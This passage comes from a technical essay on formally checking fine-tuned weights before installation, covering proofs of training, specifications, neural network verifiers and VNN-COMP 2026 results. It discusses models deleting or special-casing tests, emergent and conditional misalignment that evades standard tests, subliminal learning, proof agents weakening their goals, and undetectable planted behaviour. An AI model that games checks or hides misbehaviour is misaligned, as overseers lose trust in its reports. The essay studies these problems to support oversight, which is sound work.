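Much of the overhead comes from the arithmetic. AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, but many of these proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. According to Xia and colleagues, one LoRA step on a 7-billion-weight model requires about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, though not all at once.

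The proof uses whole-number arithmetic, but the processor trained the model with rounded decimal numbers, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this difference acceptable for proving a model's answers but not for proving its training. A gate would have to either install the whole-number version of the weights or accept a proof about a slightly different file from the one it installs.

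A trainer can provide a weaker guarantee with far less overhead. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every step, then replays a random 1% of the steps to see whether they followed the declared program. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long. If replay were the only safeguard, a single false step would escape detection 99% of the time, while 500 false steps would all escape about 0.7% of the time. The method protects well against large amounts of undeclared data, but it is not sound in the strict sense. It also assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a deliberately obscured program that signs the records.

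Only a design exists so far for the largest training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, whereas an earlier estimate for proofs of training was a factor of about 500,000. They expect a working proof of concept to take around three years.

Even if such a proof took no resources to produce, it would show only that the company's fine-tune came from the declared script, starting weights and examples. The proof would be equally valid if the model had learned to delete tests.

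*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to checking behaviour. The trainer proves the finished model's score on a measure that an auditor chooses, such as its error on a text, and leaves the training run out of the proof. The auditor chooses the texts only after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They added up the times of operations measured separately on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof may take longer.

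The certificate is a formal statement about what the new network does, but it covers only the chosen texts. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which adapting a model to specialist text lowered its error on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised its error on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. A certificate for the biomedical score would be valid, but it would not show the higher error on the original kind of text. Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety.

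### Where the line runs

The retry limit in change (b) and the bias in the edit that gained 6.6 points are both numbers. A gate can accept a new retry limit because a formula connects that limit to the longest possible wait.

The bias's effect on memory also has a formula. A linear-attention layer keeps a running memory of the text and multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1 at each token. In a simple case the factor is 1/(1 + eᶻ⁺ᵇ), where z depends on the token and b is the bias. If z + b is 0, the layer keeps half its memory at each token. Adding 0.5 to b reduces that to about 38%. A checker could confirm this for all 48 layers, but no known formula relates faster forgetting to the number of problems solved. The model's own explanation was that its long reasoning would get stuck less often, and a test was needed to show that accuracy rose.

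Proofs about code avoid this problem by dividing the program into parts and using what has been proved about each part to prove something about the next. For the layer-8 edit, the first part would be the layers up to layer 8, and the statement to prove would be about the vectors they pass on. The algebra proves that the layer's output along u is 5% smaller than before, but nobody can derive from this the properties people care about, such as a correct final answer. The model's label for u, "excessive reasoning", is based on 40 answers.

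A neural network is also a program, made of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, all of which have exact rules. Liang and colleagues rely on this. But applying those rules to an input means carrying out the network's whole calculation. A proof about code can often avoid running through the whole program by using a fact about one part, such as "the index is current". Programmers write code so that such facts exist, but training doesn't aim for them, and nobody has found enough of them in a large network to build a proof from.

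The difficulty of proving things about a change therefore depends less on the type of file than on whether there are rules that connect the file's parts to its behaviour. Code usually has such rules, though a program full of unexplained constants could be as hard to prove things about as a network. For the weights of a large network, the only such rule is to run the whole network, either on one input at a time or on a range of inputs at once. So a useful specification for a weight change has to be about the whole network's outputs.

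## Writing down what the changed network must satisfy

The company wants change (c) to make the model fix more bugs without getting worse elsewhere. To express this as a formula, call the old model M and the new one M′. For simplicity, suppose that both always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so each gives a single answer to an input w, written M(w) or M′(w). The company could try to write its requirement in at least five ways.

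| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| A property of the outputs | for every w in a set D, R(w, M′(w)) is true |
| Higher expected utility | E[U(w, M′(w))] > E[U(w, M(w))], with w drawn from a distribution P |
| Same answers outside a named region S | for every w not in S, M′(w) = M(w) |
| A score on a fixed test set | Σᵢ g(wᵢ, M′(wᵢ)) > Σᵢ g(wᵢ, M(wᵢ)) |
| A rule in ordinary language | for every w, if Q(w) then A(M′(w)), where Q is "the user asks whether this is a human" and A is "the answer discloses that it is a machine" |

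Such a requirement can fail because one of its symbols has no formal definition, because the formula is precise but isn't what the company wants, or because the formula is right but nobody can prove that the network satisfies it. A better prover would fix only the last problem.

### A property of the outputs

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two tiny networks with the same structure and different weights. One returns exactly the larger of two numbers. The other calculates

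- h₁ = 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂
- h₂ = −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂
- h₃ = 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂

It then replaces any negative h with 0 and returns 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07. This network seems to approximate the larger number too, since it returns 3.049 for the pair (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9).

Suppose the output must be within 0.1 of the larger number whenever both inputs are between 0 and 10. Both of those pairs meet this requirement. But for (10, 0), h₁ is 3.3, h₂ becomes 0 and h₃ is 10.3, so the output is 10.853, which is 0.853 too high. A gate that required a proof for all inputs would reject these weights. Bollig shows that for networks of this type, an algorithm can always decide whether such a formula holds, given enough time.

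Some networks have a complete specification. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) study small networks whose weights a language model wrote from a plain-language description, without training. They proved 12 of 15 correct on every input in a stated domain, including a routing network on all 2³² addresses and a card-number checksum on all 10¹⁶ digit strings. The network that calculates the day of the week was initially wrong about every date, because the language model had written 4 for a constant that should have been 5. After someone edited the weights to correct this, the proof covered all dates from 1600 to 2399.

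Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that an ordinary program is simpler than a network for a rule on its own. Bollig similarly notes that if anyone could write down which pictures show a dog and which show a cat, we probably wouldn't need a network to recognise them. This doesn't hold for every task, because a correct answer can be easy to define but hard to find. For example, "the output is a valid proof of the input theorem" is a precise specification for a network that proves theorems. But a trained network would violate it whenever it failed to find a proof.

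A partial requirement is more realistic for the coding agent. The company might require that the model never write a command that deletes a file in the test folder. A short program can check this for any answer, so the formula is precise. It is also incomplete, since the model could empty a test file instead of deleting it, but the company can add clauses as it thinks of them.

The hard part is "for every w in D". If D is every input of up to n tokens, its size grows exponentially with n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that in the worst case a sound verifier that can only run the model has to try every input in D. A proof therefore has to use the structure of the network or of D.

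Most research on verifying networks has focused on local robustness, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025). A network is locally robust if small changes to an input do not change its answer. This property is useful for recognising traffic signs, but less so for a coding agent, because changing one character of a program can create or remove a bug.

### Metres and input numbers

Engineers can often write a useful requirement for a network that controls a machine, because physics connects the network's output to what happens next. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, uses the example of a simulated car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a changing crosswind. A small network takes the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed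 never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres.

Let s be the current reading, s₀ the previous one and c the network's output. The proof needs only one fact about the network, which is that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

−1.25 < c + 2s − s₀ < 1.25

To see where 1.25 comes from, suppose that in each step the car moves sideways by its velocity plus the wind. If nothing changed, it would next move as far as it just did, from its current position p to 2p − p₀, where p₀ is its previous position. The network's correction adds c. The requirement keeps 2p − p₀ + c, as calculated from the sensor readings, within 1.25 metres of the centre. Sensor errors can add up to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 metres, and a shift in the wind can add 1 metre. The next position is therefore within 3 metres of the centre, which is still on the road, and the same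 argument applies to the next step.

But the network doesn't receive metres. Ordinary code first rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so x₀ = (s + 4)/8 and x₁ = (s₀ + 4)/8. With y as the network's output, the requirement becomes

2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y < 5.25, for x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625

A reader could hardly tell that this formula is about a road. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the problem of connecting proofs about the world with proofs about the network's numbers, and their language Vehicle is meant to close it. An engineer writes the requirement once, in metres, along with the rescaling, and a compiler produces the version about x₀, x₁ and y. An automated prover then searches for inputs that violate it. If there are none, a proof assistant combines this result with the proof about the car.

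The requirement stays the same when someone retrains the controller. Vehicle stores a hash of the network file with the prover's result, so if the file changes, the proof about the car fails and the prover has to check the new weights. This is essentially a formal gate for weight changes, although Vehicle accepts the prover's result without checking a separate proof. It also shows that people can sometimes state formally what new weights must do.

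Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy scenario. A real car also has to avoid obstacles and reach its destination, in much more complicated surroundings. They add that Vehicle is not currently easy to apply to language and vision, because those fields "defy clearly defined correctness criteria".

### A rule in ordinary language

The disclosure rule in the table comes from Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*. Several proposed laws would require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when a user asks. People can ask this in almost unlimited ways, sometimes with typing errors, and nobody has a formula for Q that covers them all.

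One approach is to define Q geometrically. An embedding function turns each sentence into a vector, and researchers draw a region around the vectors of known examples. They then try to prove that a network classifies every vector in the region as a question about being human. This is a precise statement, but Casadio and colleagues found two problems with it. Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in such a region correspond to real sentences, so the proof may cover very little that anyone would type. The region can also include vectors of sentences with a different meaning. When they asked a language model to rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence's vector falls inside the region, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

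An engineer can reverse the car's rescaling to turn any pair of input numbers back into metres. But most vectors do not correspond to any sentence, so it is hard for people to see what a region contains.

The company could instead define Q with a second network that recognises such questions. The formula would then be precise, but a proof of it would only show that the new model agrees with the second network, including where the second network is wrong.

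Software can help catch a formula that mistranslates a clear rule, but it can't provide a definition that nobody has. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one model translates a formal statement back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another judges whether the translation and the requirement express the same guarantee. Such a judge can miss errors. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language-model judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that language models had written. They also warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove, which is another reason for the company to write the specification itself.

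Sometimes a rule has two readings that no answer can satisfy at once. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* proves that a checker sound for both readings must then reject every answer. In its example, a person privately chooses 0 or 1, and the agent's task is to output that number. If only that person can reveal the choice, an agent that must never be wrong has to ask or give no answer.

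### Expected utility and test scores

The utility formula in the table has the same form as the Gödel machine's condition for a rewrite, and it comes closest to what the company wants. But it isn't a specification until someone defines P, the distribution of future tasks, and U, the value of each answer.

The company could define P as a random draw from last year's bug reports, and U as 1 if the answer passes the tests attached to the report and 0 otherwise. Expected utility is then an average over a finite list, which is a test score. Defining P over next year's bug reports would match the company's aim better, but nobody can write down that distribution.

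A requirement about a fixed test set is easy to state and can be easy to verify. Suppose the company has 200 bug reports and the old model fixes 120. It could require the new model to fix at least 125, including all 120 that the old model fixes. A trusted program can prove that the new model meets this requirement by running it on all 200 reports and checking which ones it fixes.

The formula leaves out too much. A model that had memorised the 200 answers and could do nothing else would satisfy it, and so would a model that had learned to make a test pass by special-casing the inputs the test checks. Keeping the reports out of the training data rules out simple memorisation, but the requirement still covers only 200 inputs.

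### The same answers outside a named region

A relational property uses the old model as the reference, just as change (a) used the old search function, so the company only has to define the inputs for which the answers must stay the same.

Such requirements can already be written in the standard format that neural network provers use. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of it. The previous version allowed only one network per query, but the new one can declare two with the same structure and different weights, for example to prove that they are equivalent on a region after retraining. A solver searches the region for an input on which the outputs differ, and if none exists, the networks are equivalent there. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a method that bounds the difference between two networks directly,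 which gives tighter results than bounding each network separately.

Change (d) comes close to having a complete relational specification. It is meant to make the model use a library function's new name, so the company could require that

M′(w) = M(w) with every old name replaced by the new one

This specification is precise but not quite right, because if a user asks what the function used to be called, the answer should still contain the old name. A program that replaces the name in the model's output would also meet the specification without changing any weights.

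For change (c), the company has to define the region S. If S is "requests to fix a bug", the definition is in ordinary language again. If the agent's code always puts the same header on bug reports, S can be the set of inputs that start with that header. But if the agent uses the model only for bug reports, S contains every input the model will get, and the requirement rules out nothing.

Suppose the same model also answers customers' questions. The fine-tune could be a LoRA adapter that ordinary code switches on only for inputs with the header. All other inputs would go through the original weights alone, so M′(w) = M(w) would hold by construction, and a proof would need to cover only the switching code. This requirement is useful and new weights can meet it, but it doesn't restrict what the model might do with bug reports.

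If the fine-tune changes the weights for every input, exact equality is too strict, since harmless differences in wording would violate it. The company could allow a tolerance, for example that no next-token probability changes by more than 0.01. But tolerances add up, so after 50 changes a probability could have moved by 0.5 even though every change passed. Comparing each new model with the original instead of its predecessor prevents this, but it also limits how much the model can ever improve outside S.

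A requirement on one change can therefore be much weaker than a full specification of the network, because it only has to preserve a property the network already has. If the first model never deletes tests and every change provably preserves this, no later model deletes them either. The company can then measure improvement by testing, as it did with the speed of the new search function. A mistake matters more here, though, because no proof covers the new model's answers inside S, and they may be harmful if the company misjudges the model there.

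### What a fine-tune changes besides its task

Experiments on emergent misalignment show that fine-tuning a network on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated tasks. A fine-tune on bug reports may therefore affect more than bug reports, so the company can't work out S just by reading the training data.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code and not warn the user. The dataset had 6,000 requests for Python code, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, though the training data contained nothing like that. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected for showing interesting behaviour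 and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way.

Other data can have the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance made GPT-4o more misaligned than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice, which a reviewer would be less likely to notice, had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Even training a model to have good values can have unexpected side effects, according to *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026).

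To test how common the effect is, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds each, and compared the results on 240 neutral sentence openings. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both among the largest, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code with both seeds. Another three were more misaligned with one seed but not the other, so the same data and settings can have different effects depending on chance.

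They also found that the misalignment appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before it became measurably misaligned. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. Their result is useful for training, but they found the stopping points by testing for misalignment, so it doesn't provide a limit that a gate could prove.

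Tests can also miss the effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they told the model to format its answers as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure examples, the rate was 22.3%, and for GPT-4.1 it was 31.2%. A gate that required a good score on the standard questions would have accepted this version of GPT-4o.

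The stated purpose of the data doesn't provide a limit either. Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that users requested for teaching, and those models did not seem misaligned. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the same data was misaligned when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

Researchers disagree about how surprising this is. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should explain emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activations before fine-tuning could partly predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the reason for such broad generalisation an open question, and notes that measured rates change substantially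 with the judge and the threshold. A proof needs a bound that always holds, so a prediction that is often right is not enough for one, though it can help a company choose its data.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an even less visible route, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the "student", on those numbers. With GPT-4.1 nano, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a misaligned teacher could also make the student misaligned. The effect largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model.

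A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + δ, where δ is small. For a given input, let J be the matrix of slopes that shows how the output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ. One training step that moves the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap of this change with δ is

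δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

This is never negative, so when the student learns to imitate the teacher on any input, including lists of numbers, its weights move either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. Removing every mention of owls from the data doesn't change that.

If the coding agent is trained on its own past answers, teacher and student share a starting point in this way, and reading the data would not be enough to show what the student will learn. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used subliminal learning as one of several ways to search for ordinary-looking datasets with hidden effects. They found 6,575 such datasets, covering eight behaviours. The best current models predicted these effects better than people did.

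A relational requirement would have caught the original case. GPT-4o's answers to questions unrelated to code had changed, so no valid proof could have shown that they were the same. But a harmless fine-tune would probably fail too, unless the company could define which differences matter and prove that none of them occur.

### A fixed check around changing weights

The company could also write a specification for each answer instead of for the network. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, from October 2026, analyses what an agent can gain by modifying itself when the interface that checks its answers stays fixed.

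In this analysis, R(x, z) means that z is a correct answer to task x. One fixed program decides which modified versions of the agent to admit, another decides what evidence a version may use, and a third checks answers. All three have time limits that grow at most polynomially with the size of the task. The analysis assumes that whenever an admitted version has an answer accepted, the answer is correct according to R. Now take every task that some admitted version could solve, after any admitted history h of changes:

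L_env = { x : for some admitted history h and version c, the interface accepts an answer to x from c }

L_env belongs to the same complexity class as the tasks a single version can solve, because the history and the version are strings of limited length. The agent can submit them with its answer, and the interface can check everything together. If the agent proposes an answer and a deterministic program checks it, the class is NP, the problems whose solutions a program can check quickly.

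With the interface fixed, new weights can change how often an agent finds an acceptable answer, but not which answers are acceptable. A small experiment without a neural network illustrates this. A search program had to repair Boolean programs, with 2,187 possible targets. It needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average when it tried candidates blindly, and about 10 when it used the checker's counterexamples to rule candidates out. Both methods could solve exactly the same tasks.

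The analysis doesn't show that arbitrary self-modifying software has a sound test for admission. Every admitted version must separately be proved to meet the assumptions, and checking its syntax isn't enough. The result is about which solutions exist, so it doesn't give the probability that an agent will find them or guarantee that later versions are better. It doesn't cover a process without a common resource limit, and the analysis must be redone if a change alters the checker.

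For the coding agent, the fixed check could be that a patch passes the test suite and doesn't change the test files. R would then mean exactly that, which is weaker than "the bug is fixed". The company could install the fine-tune without writing a specification for the network, because the check would still apply to every patch. But when the model answers a customer directly, nothing checks the answer before the customer reads it, so any guarantee about those answers has to come from a proof about the new weights.

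## Proving a stated property of the changed network

Suppose the company has managed to write a requirement for its new network. The gate then needs a proof that the network meets the requirement on every permitted input. Programs called neural network verifiers search for such proofs. A network with two hidden units is enough to show how they work.

### Bounds and cases

The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and calculates

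y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU replaces a negative number with 0 and leaves any other number unchanged. The requirement is y ≥ 0.

The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU doesn't change that. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting puts y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the requirement. For y to reach −1, the sum would have to be 0 while the difference is 1, and no permitted pair of inputs gives both. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule out −1 because it treats the two terms as unrelated, as the Linux kernel's analysis did with the two records in the buffer.

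Linear bounds keep some of the connection. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its two endpoints. The first ReLU changes nothing, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. So

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

The right-hand side is never below −0.5. That is better than −1, but it still doesn't prove the requirement.

Splitting into cases proves that y is at least 0. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU also changes nothing, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0. If x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU gives 0, and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0. These two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

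Suppose a fine-tune changes one weight, so that the second term becomes ReLU(1.1x₁ − x₂). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, which violates the requirement. The old proof doesn't apply to this network, because it relied on y being 2x₂ in one of the cases, where y is now 2x₂ − 0.1x₁. Unless the gate can bound how much the change affects the output, it has to run the verifier again. Testing could easily miss the problem, because the new network fails only where x₂ is less than a twentieth of x₁, which is 2.5% of the possible inputs. Ten random tests would all miss it 78% of the time.

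The proof needed only one split because the bounds had already decided the other unit. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 10 of them give up to 1,024 cases and 50 give up to about 10¹⁵. Checking 10¹⁵ cases at a million per second would take more than 30 years.

Verifiers avoid most of these cases with branch and bound. They bound the output, split on one undecided unit if the bound is too weak, and bound the output again on each side. Once a bound proves the requirement for one branch, the verifier can skip every case in it. The search ends when every branch is proved or the verifier finds an input that violates the requirement.

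### How hard the problem is in general

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in NP. A well-known problem of this kind is 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is a statement such as "p or q or not r".

A small network can express the same question. Let each variable be an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(r − p − q) gives 1 if the clause "p or q or not r" is false and 0 if it is true. The network has one such unit per clause, and their sum is 0 exactly when every clause is true. An input could also be a fraction, so the network calculates a second sum by adding p − ReLU(2p − 1) for each variable p. Each term is 0 only when its variable is 0 or 1. The requirement is that no input makes both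 sums 0. Any input that violates it is a solution to the 3-SAT problem, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT fast.

The theorem covers feed-forward ReLU networks and requirements expressed as linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs. It is also a worst-case result, and many actual cases are much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the tools settled all 100 networks encoding random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, with a time limit that averaged about 100 seconds.

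NP-completeness may also make some proofs too long for a formal gate to check quickly. To prove that a network violates its requirement, it is enough to give an input that causes the violation, which anyone can check by running the network once. But unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most theorists doubt, some networks that meet their requirement have only extremely long proofs that they do. For those networks, both the prover and the checker would need a very long time, and the gate would lose the advantage that checking a proof is easier than finding one.

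Whether an algorithm can decide a property of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, depends on how transformers are defined. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove that no algorithm can decide whether a transformer encoder, which reads a whole input at once, accepts any input at all, if encoders are defined as they usually are in theoretical work on expressive power. They also find practical settings where the question becomes decidable because numbers have a fixed width, as on a real computer. In some of these settings the problem is still NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

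A model with fixed weights, fixed-width numbers and a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle a program could check a property by trying them all. The problem is therefore decidable, but there are far too many inputs to try, even at a length of ten tokens. Cryptographers have also shown, under standard assumptions, that a network can contain planted behaviour that no efficient test detects.

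### What Rice's and Gödel's theorems rule out

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues from several classical theorems that formal checks on advanced AI are impossible even in principle. One is Rice's theorem, which concerns any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

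No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is safe. For any program A, we can write a program B that runs A and then, if A finishes, does something forbidden. B is safe exactly when A runs forever. An algorithm that could decide whether any given program is safe could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic also leaves some true statements unprovable, so some safe programs may have no proof of safety.

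Both theorems are about unrestricted programs, which may run forever. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and stops at a token limit, so it can't serve as B. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can decide safety for any one fixed finite system. He then cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem, that no algorithm can decide whether a statement holds in all finite structures, and concludes that nobody can certify safety across every possible finite hardware configuration. But a gate only has to certify one file of weights at a time, to run on known hardware.

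Another theorem in the paper is about self-modification, but it does not apply to a sound gate, which installs only versions that are proved safe. Let Φ be the rule that turns each version of a system into the next one. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every version, whether Φ preserves a given safety property. It assumes that Φ turns at least one safe version into an unsafe one, and a sound gate prevents this. If the first version is safe and the gate itself never changes, every later version is safe too, by the same induction as for the compilers.

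A file of weights does nothing until someone runs it, so a gate can finish checking each new version before it is installed. Gumbau Mezquita objects that rechecking each version leaves a period in which the new system acts without a certificate. That would be true of a system that changes first and is checked afterwards.

The paper also classes proof-carrying code among the methods that must give up something, such as the freedom to make any change. This is a familiar limitation of a sound gate, which has to reject some good changes. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) makes a similar claim.

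*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that every sound verifier, whatever its computing power, is limited in what it can prove about individual systems, because a single instance may contain more information than a formal system can describe. But a computation that finishes can settle whether a finite network meets a bounded requirement, and ordinary arithmetic can prove the result of any such computation, however long the proof has to be.

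The remaining difficulty is the search, which Gumbau Mezquita aptly compares to chess. Chess has a finite number of positions, around 10⁴⁴ by his figure, and each has a correct evaluation, but nobody can calculate them all.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The best evidence of what neural network verifiers can currently do comes from their annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and adjusts the slopes of the bounds to tighten them. It settled 3,164 problems, proving that the requirement held in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on six groups of problems.

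| Networks | Weights | Requirement | Time limit | Proved | Violated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | correct turn advice in stated situations | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | same class for every vector in a box | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | same class after tiny pixel changes | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 200 |
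| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | same class after pixel changes | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same class after tiny pixel changes | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | same class after pixel changes | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 45 |

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. Each network has 300 ReLU units, so in principle there are about 10⁹⁰ cases. When researchers first verified these networks, each problem took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. A company that retrained such a controller could run the verifier on every new set of weights, much as Vehicle does for the simulated car.

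The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 requirements for VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but settled only 123 of 200 for transformers with fewer than 80,000. The VGG-16 requirements cover input changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. If the changes are small enough, the bounds decide most units without a split, which is probably why these proofs are feasible.

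Transformers are harder to verify partly because of attention, the step in which each token's vector takes in information from other tokens. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic allows x times x to be −1 because it treats the two factors as unrelated, though a square is never negative. Attention also uses softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1. With two scores between 0 and 1, each share lies between 0.27 and 0.73, but interval arithmetic allows both to be 0.73 at once, for a total of 1.46. These errors grow from layer to layer.

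The transformers in the competition were also unusually easy to verify. They had two or three layers, and the designers replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler kind. The requirement was that an image keeps its class when each colour value changes by at most 1/255. The two networks classified only about 60% and 62% of unaltered test images correctly. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) are among several recent papers on certifying softmax and attention.

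The sentence classifiers come closest to the disclosure rule for chatbots, since one of them has to recognise the question that triggers the rule. But that classifier is a small network that receives 30 numbers from a language model, and the proof doesn't cover the language model. The classifiers also violated the requirement on 662 of the 1,080 boxes.

The competition also had a few relational problems. In a new set based on ACAS Xu, each problem seems to compare two networks with the same structure, as a gate would compare the old and new weights. α,β-CROWN proved the requirement in 46 of the 50 problems and found counterexamples in the other four.

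A gate also depends on the verifier's answers being correct. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result and the fourth-placed tool had 94. A wrongly reported proof is the more serious error because it makes the gate accept a change that violates the requirement, while a wrongly reported violation only causes a needless rejection. One tool, SobolBox, reports that a requirement holds when its samples and searches find no violation, and its developer calls these answers unsound.

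Such errors can be hard to notice. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The set's designers had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would probably have done well. Ladner and colleagues note that this set may not reveal unsound tools.

If a verifier produced a proof that a small checker could check, only the checker would need to be trusted. For the two-unit network, the proof would be the two cases with one line of algebra each. The competition doesn't require such proofs yet, though the organisers name them as a long-term goal. Without them, a gate that relies on a verifier's answer depends on the whole verifier being correct. For example, the developers of vibecheck, the tool in second place, made it in two months with Claude Code, a coding agent. It settled 3,108 problems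 with no recorded errors, but that record doesn't prove the tool is sound.

Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the installed network rounds its numbers. An output very close to the limit can therefore meet the requirement in exact arithmetic and violate it on a particular processor. For this reason, the competition ran every counterexample on a fixed version of standard software. A gate could require a small margin to allow for rounding, or use a verifier that accounts for it, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors.

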